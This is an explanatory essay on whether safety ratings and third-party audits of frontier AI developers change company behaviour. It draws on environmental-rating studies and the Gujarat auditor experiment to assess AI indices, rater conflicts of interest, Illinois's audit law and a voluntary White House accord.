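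Interviews and internal documents can also help show whether a rating changed what companies do. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which in 2018 ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher reviewed the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies, 14 civil society organisations and other groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Similar evidence for an AI rating might be a memo, written the week after publication, that gives the company's grade as the reason for a new policy. Tegmark has described internal discussions, but he has not published evidence of this kind.

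### How polluters respond to ratings

Researchers have studied environmental ratings for much longer. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) looked at several hundred companies rated by KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies got their first rating without having done anything to prompt it. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect was stronger in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap.

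If AI developers behave in the same way, a bad grade should most affect practices that are easy to change. A company can write a whistleblowing policy in a few weeks, but protecting its models from a foreign intelligence service may take years and slow its research. The pattern is unclear so far, because Meta and xAI had the same poor grade in December 2025 and then moved in opposite directions.

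American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could see whether a company with a poor rating had become cleaner. Raters of AI developers mostly use a company's own publications both to grade it and to decide whether it has improved, so it is hard to tell whether the company is behaving better or has only improved its documents.

Ratings may also affect unrated companies. The sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found in *Can ratings have indirect effects?* that companies often cut their emissions when more of their peers had environmental ratings. The effect depended on whether the company itself had a rating, whether that rating was good, and often on competition and regulation. This gives raters a reason to cover more developers, but the variation makes it risky to assume the same effect in AI.

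### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An audit is supposed to be more reliable than a company's own report. In most industries, though, the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

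The Indian state of Gujarat required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left about half of the factories under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
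3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for soot and other particles. When engineers measured the same factories, 59% were over it. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings were falsely reported as legal.

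The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories' readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest factories.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. For instance, repeat measurements do little good if an auditor can still win clients by being known as lenient.

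They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several ways. An engineer can measure soot with a standard instrument, but no instrument measures how well a company has handled the risk of a rogue model. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms in each year of the trial, while few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers. If six developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about one repeat a year. Gujarat's regulator also had real power, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the trial.

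The result about incentives is more likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Auditors needed certification, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. They had to have suitable degrees, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. These safeguards did not produce honest reports while factories chose and paid the auditors.

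### Raising a score without becoming safer

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. AI developers can aim for a good rating in several ways.

A company that wanted to raise its score would naturally start with whatever is easiest, such as describing its model's risks before evaluating them. In the 2024 transparency index, 12 of 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five had evaluated the risk of accidental harm and only four the risk of deliberate misuse.

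A developer can also choose what the rater looks at. In 2024, developers picked the model they were scored on, and the researchers could not verify that it was the most important one. Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small model with open weights. The company may have had a good reason, but the choice shows how a developer could submit a well-documented model and keep quiet about a more dangerous one.

The AI Safety Index is harder to manipulate in this way, because the institute chooses the models and its reviewers read the evidence. But overall grades still depend partly on paperwork. Suppose Mistral raised its grade for information sharing from a D- to a B+, the same as Anthropic's, by publishing its models' instructions, signing voluntary codes, answering the survey and reporting more about risks. Its overall score would rise by at least 0.38, from 0.33 to about 0.71, turning its F into a D-.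 This would give outsiders useful information, but Mistral would not have tested or changed any of its models.

A different weakness of benchmarks is that a company can train its model to refuse requests like those in a public test without making it any better at recognising new requests it should refuse.

Raters can respond by keeping some of their questions secret, changing the indicators, or checking a random sample of companies' claims. Each approach has a drawback. For example, when the transparency index replaced most of its indicators in 2025, it was harder to tell which companies had become less open. Secret questions make it harder for a company to challenge an unfair mark.

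### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. One of the 37 indicators in its index is whether a company has endorsed that statement. This is a poor test of how careful a company is, because a careful company might think a ban unwise, and signing doesn't require a company to change anything.

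The indicator's direct effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, it could change a company's overall score by at most 4.3 / 60, or about 0.07. That could still change a grade as close to a boundary as Google DeepMind's. The institute would lose little by reporting endorsements separately and leaving them out of the grades.

Axios also noted that several of the seven reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who are seriously worried about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but people with no financial stake can still have strong opinions. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably affect their judgements. Reviewers who thought the danger was exaggerated would not be neutral either, and many leaders of AI companies say they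 share the current panel's concerns.

A reviewer who is very worried about AI will probably mark every company down, which affects the grades more than the ranking. Readers can therefore be more confident that Anthropic did better than Meta than that Anthropic deserved exactly a C+. If the institute published each reviewer's grades anonymously, readers could see how far the results depend on a few severe markers. The institute could also check the raters much as the engineers checked auditors in Gujarat, by asking a second panel with different views to redo a random 20% of the 54 domain grades, or only about 11.

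Other raters have closer ties to the industry. SaferAI rated G42's framework, which it had helped to write. Gray Swan compares OpenAI's models with competitors' models, although its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan's results don't suggest favouritism, since a Google model came first in one of its tests, but a buyer should know about the connection before relying on them.

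Bommasani and colleagues set a good example by listing their own ties in detail. Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which runs open-weights models for customers and could benefit from an index in which open developers do well. Shayne Longpre had worked on projects connected to BigCode, whose model came first in 2024. Double scoring helps limit bias, and the published reports let others rescore the companies.

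Even a rater that takes no money from companies may need their cooperation. Cohere and Inflection, which were both in the 2023 transparency index, declined to take part in 2024. The index's researchers say they were generous in doubtful cases and usually rounded half-points up. They give no sign of doing this to please companies, but any rater that depends on companies volunteering has a reason to avoid offending them.

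### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028.

The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer apart from a fee that does not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It must also have "demonstrated competence", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor can hope that a favourable report will get it hired again next year. The Gujarat experiment removed this incentive, among others.

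The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and whether its senior staff have enough authority to carry out its own framework. It does not establish whether the framework is good, so a company that promised very little could pass with a better report than one that promised a lot and missed a deadline.

The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what it removed and why, if it can do so without revealing the secret. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives the state access to the full report. An auditor's most serious finding could therefore be missing from both the public's copy and the state's copy.

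The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier text of the law, required the auditor to name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain what information they had reviewed. It gave the developer 30 days to publish. If the final law kept these rules, readers will know more about the auditors than they usually know about the outsiders who test models today.

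Developers helped shape the Illinois law. OpenAI endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The X Radio reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and protecting company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments may have made the audits more practical, and they don't mean that the companies weakened the audits. But support from the companies to be audited is not evidence that the audits will be strict.

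A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a repeat offence. Anthropic raised about 27,000 times the larger fine when it sold shares to the public, so a large developer will probably worry more about a bad report than about the penalty.

California has considered a different approach, a register of auditors. Under AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, anyone carrying out an AI audit required by state law would have to register with a state agency, and the public could report auditors' misconduct to that agency. SB 53 does not require frontier developers to have an audit, so the register alone would do little to check them.

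A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the government license and supervise the organisations that audit large developers, though DLA Piper says the developers would still hire the auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Licensed auditors would risk losing their licences if they wrote false reports, but many auditors in Gujarat wrote false reports even though they could lose their certification.

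### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It applies to companies across the country without Congress having to act first, but it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave without a legal penalty.

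Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a long period, like the METR researchers at Anthropic and the four groups that OpenAI has agreed to admit. Before a release, they can see problems that an annual auditor might discover months later.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checkers? | Who pays them? | What do they see? | What do they report, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
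| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Material they reasonably need to check compliance | A full report to the developer; a redacted one to the state and the public |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 version) | Depends on the law requiring the audit | Depends on that law | Depends on that law | Depends on that law |
| White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
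| METR researchers at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Unclear; METR's policy has been not to accept payment for evaluations | New Claude models, with access similar to employees' | Unclear |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Emissions at the factory | Pollution readings to the factory and the regulator |

Embedded evaluators probably see the most, but they depend on the company's goodwill to stay. They may also come to share the company's views. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias. An evaluator with a fixed term, outside funding and a guaranteed right to publish would have less to lose by criticising the company.

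Illinois could also borrow from Gujarat. Illinois law already makes large developers share the cost of running the scheme, so the state could add auditors' fees to that charge. It could assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat part of one audit each year.
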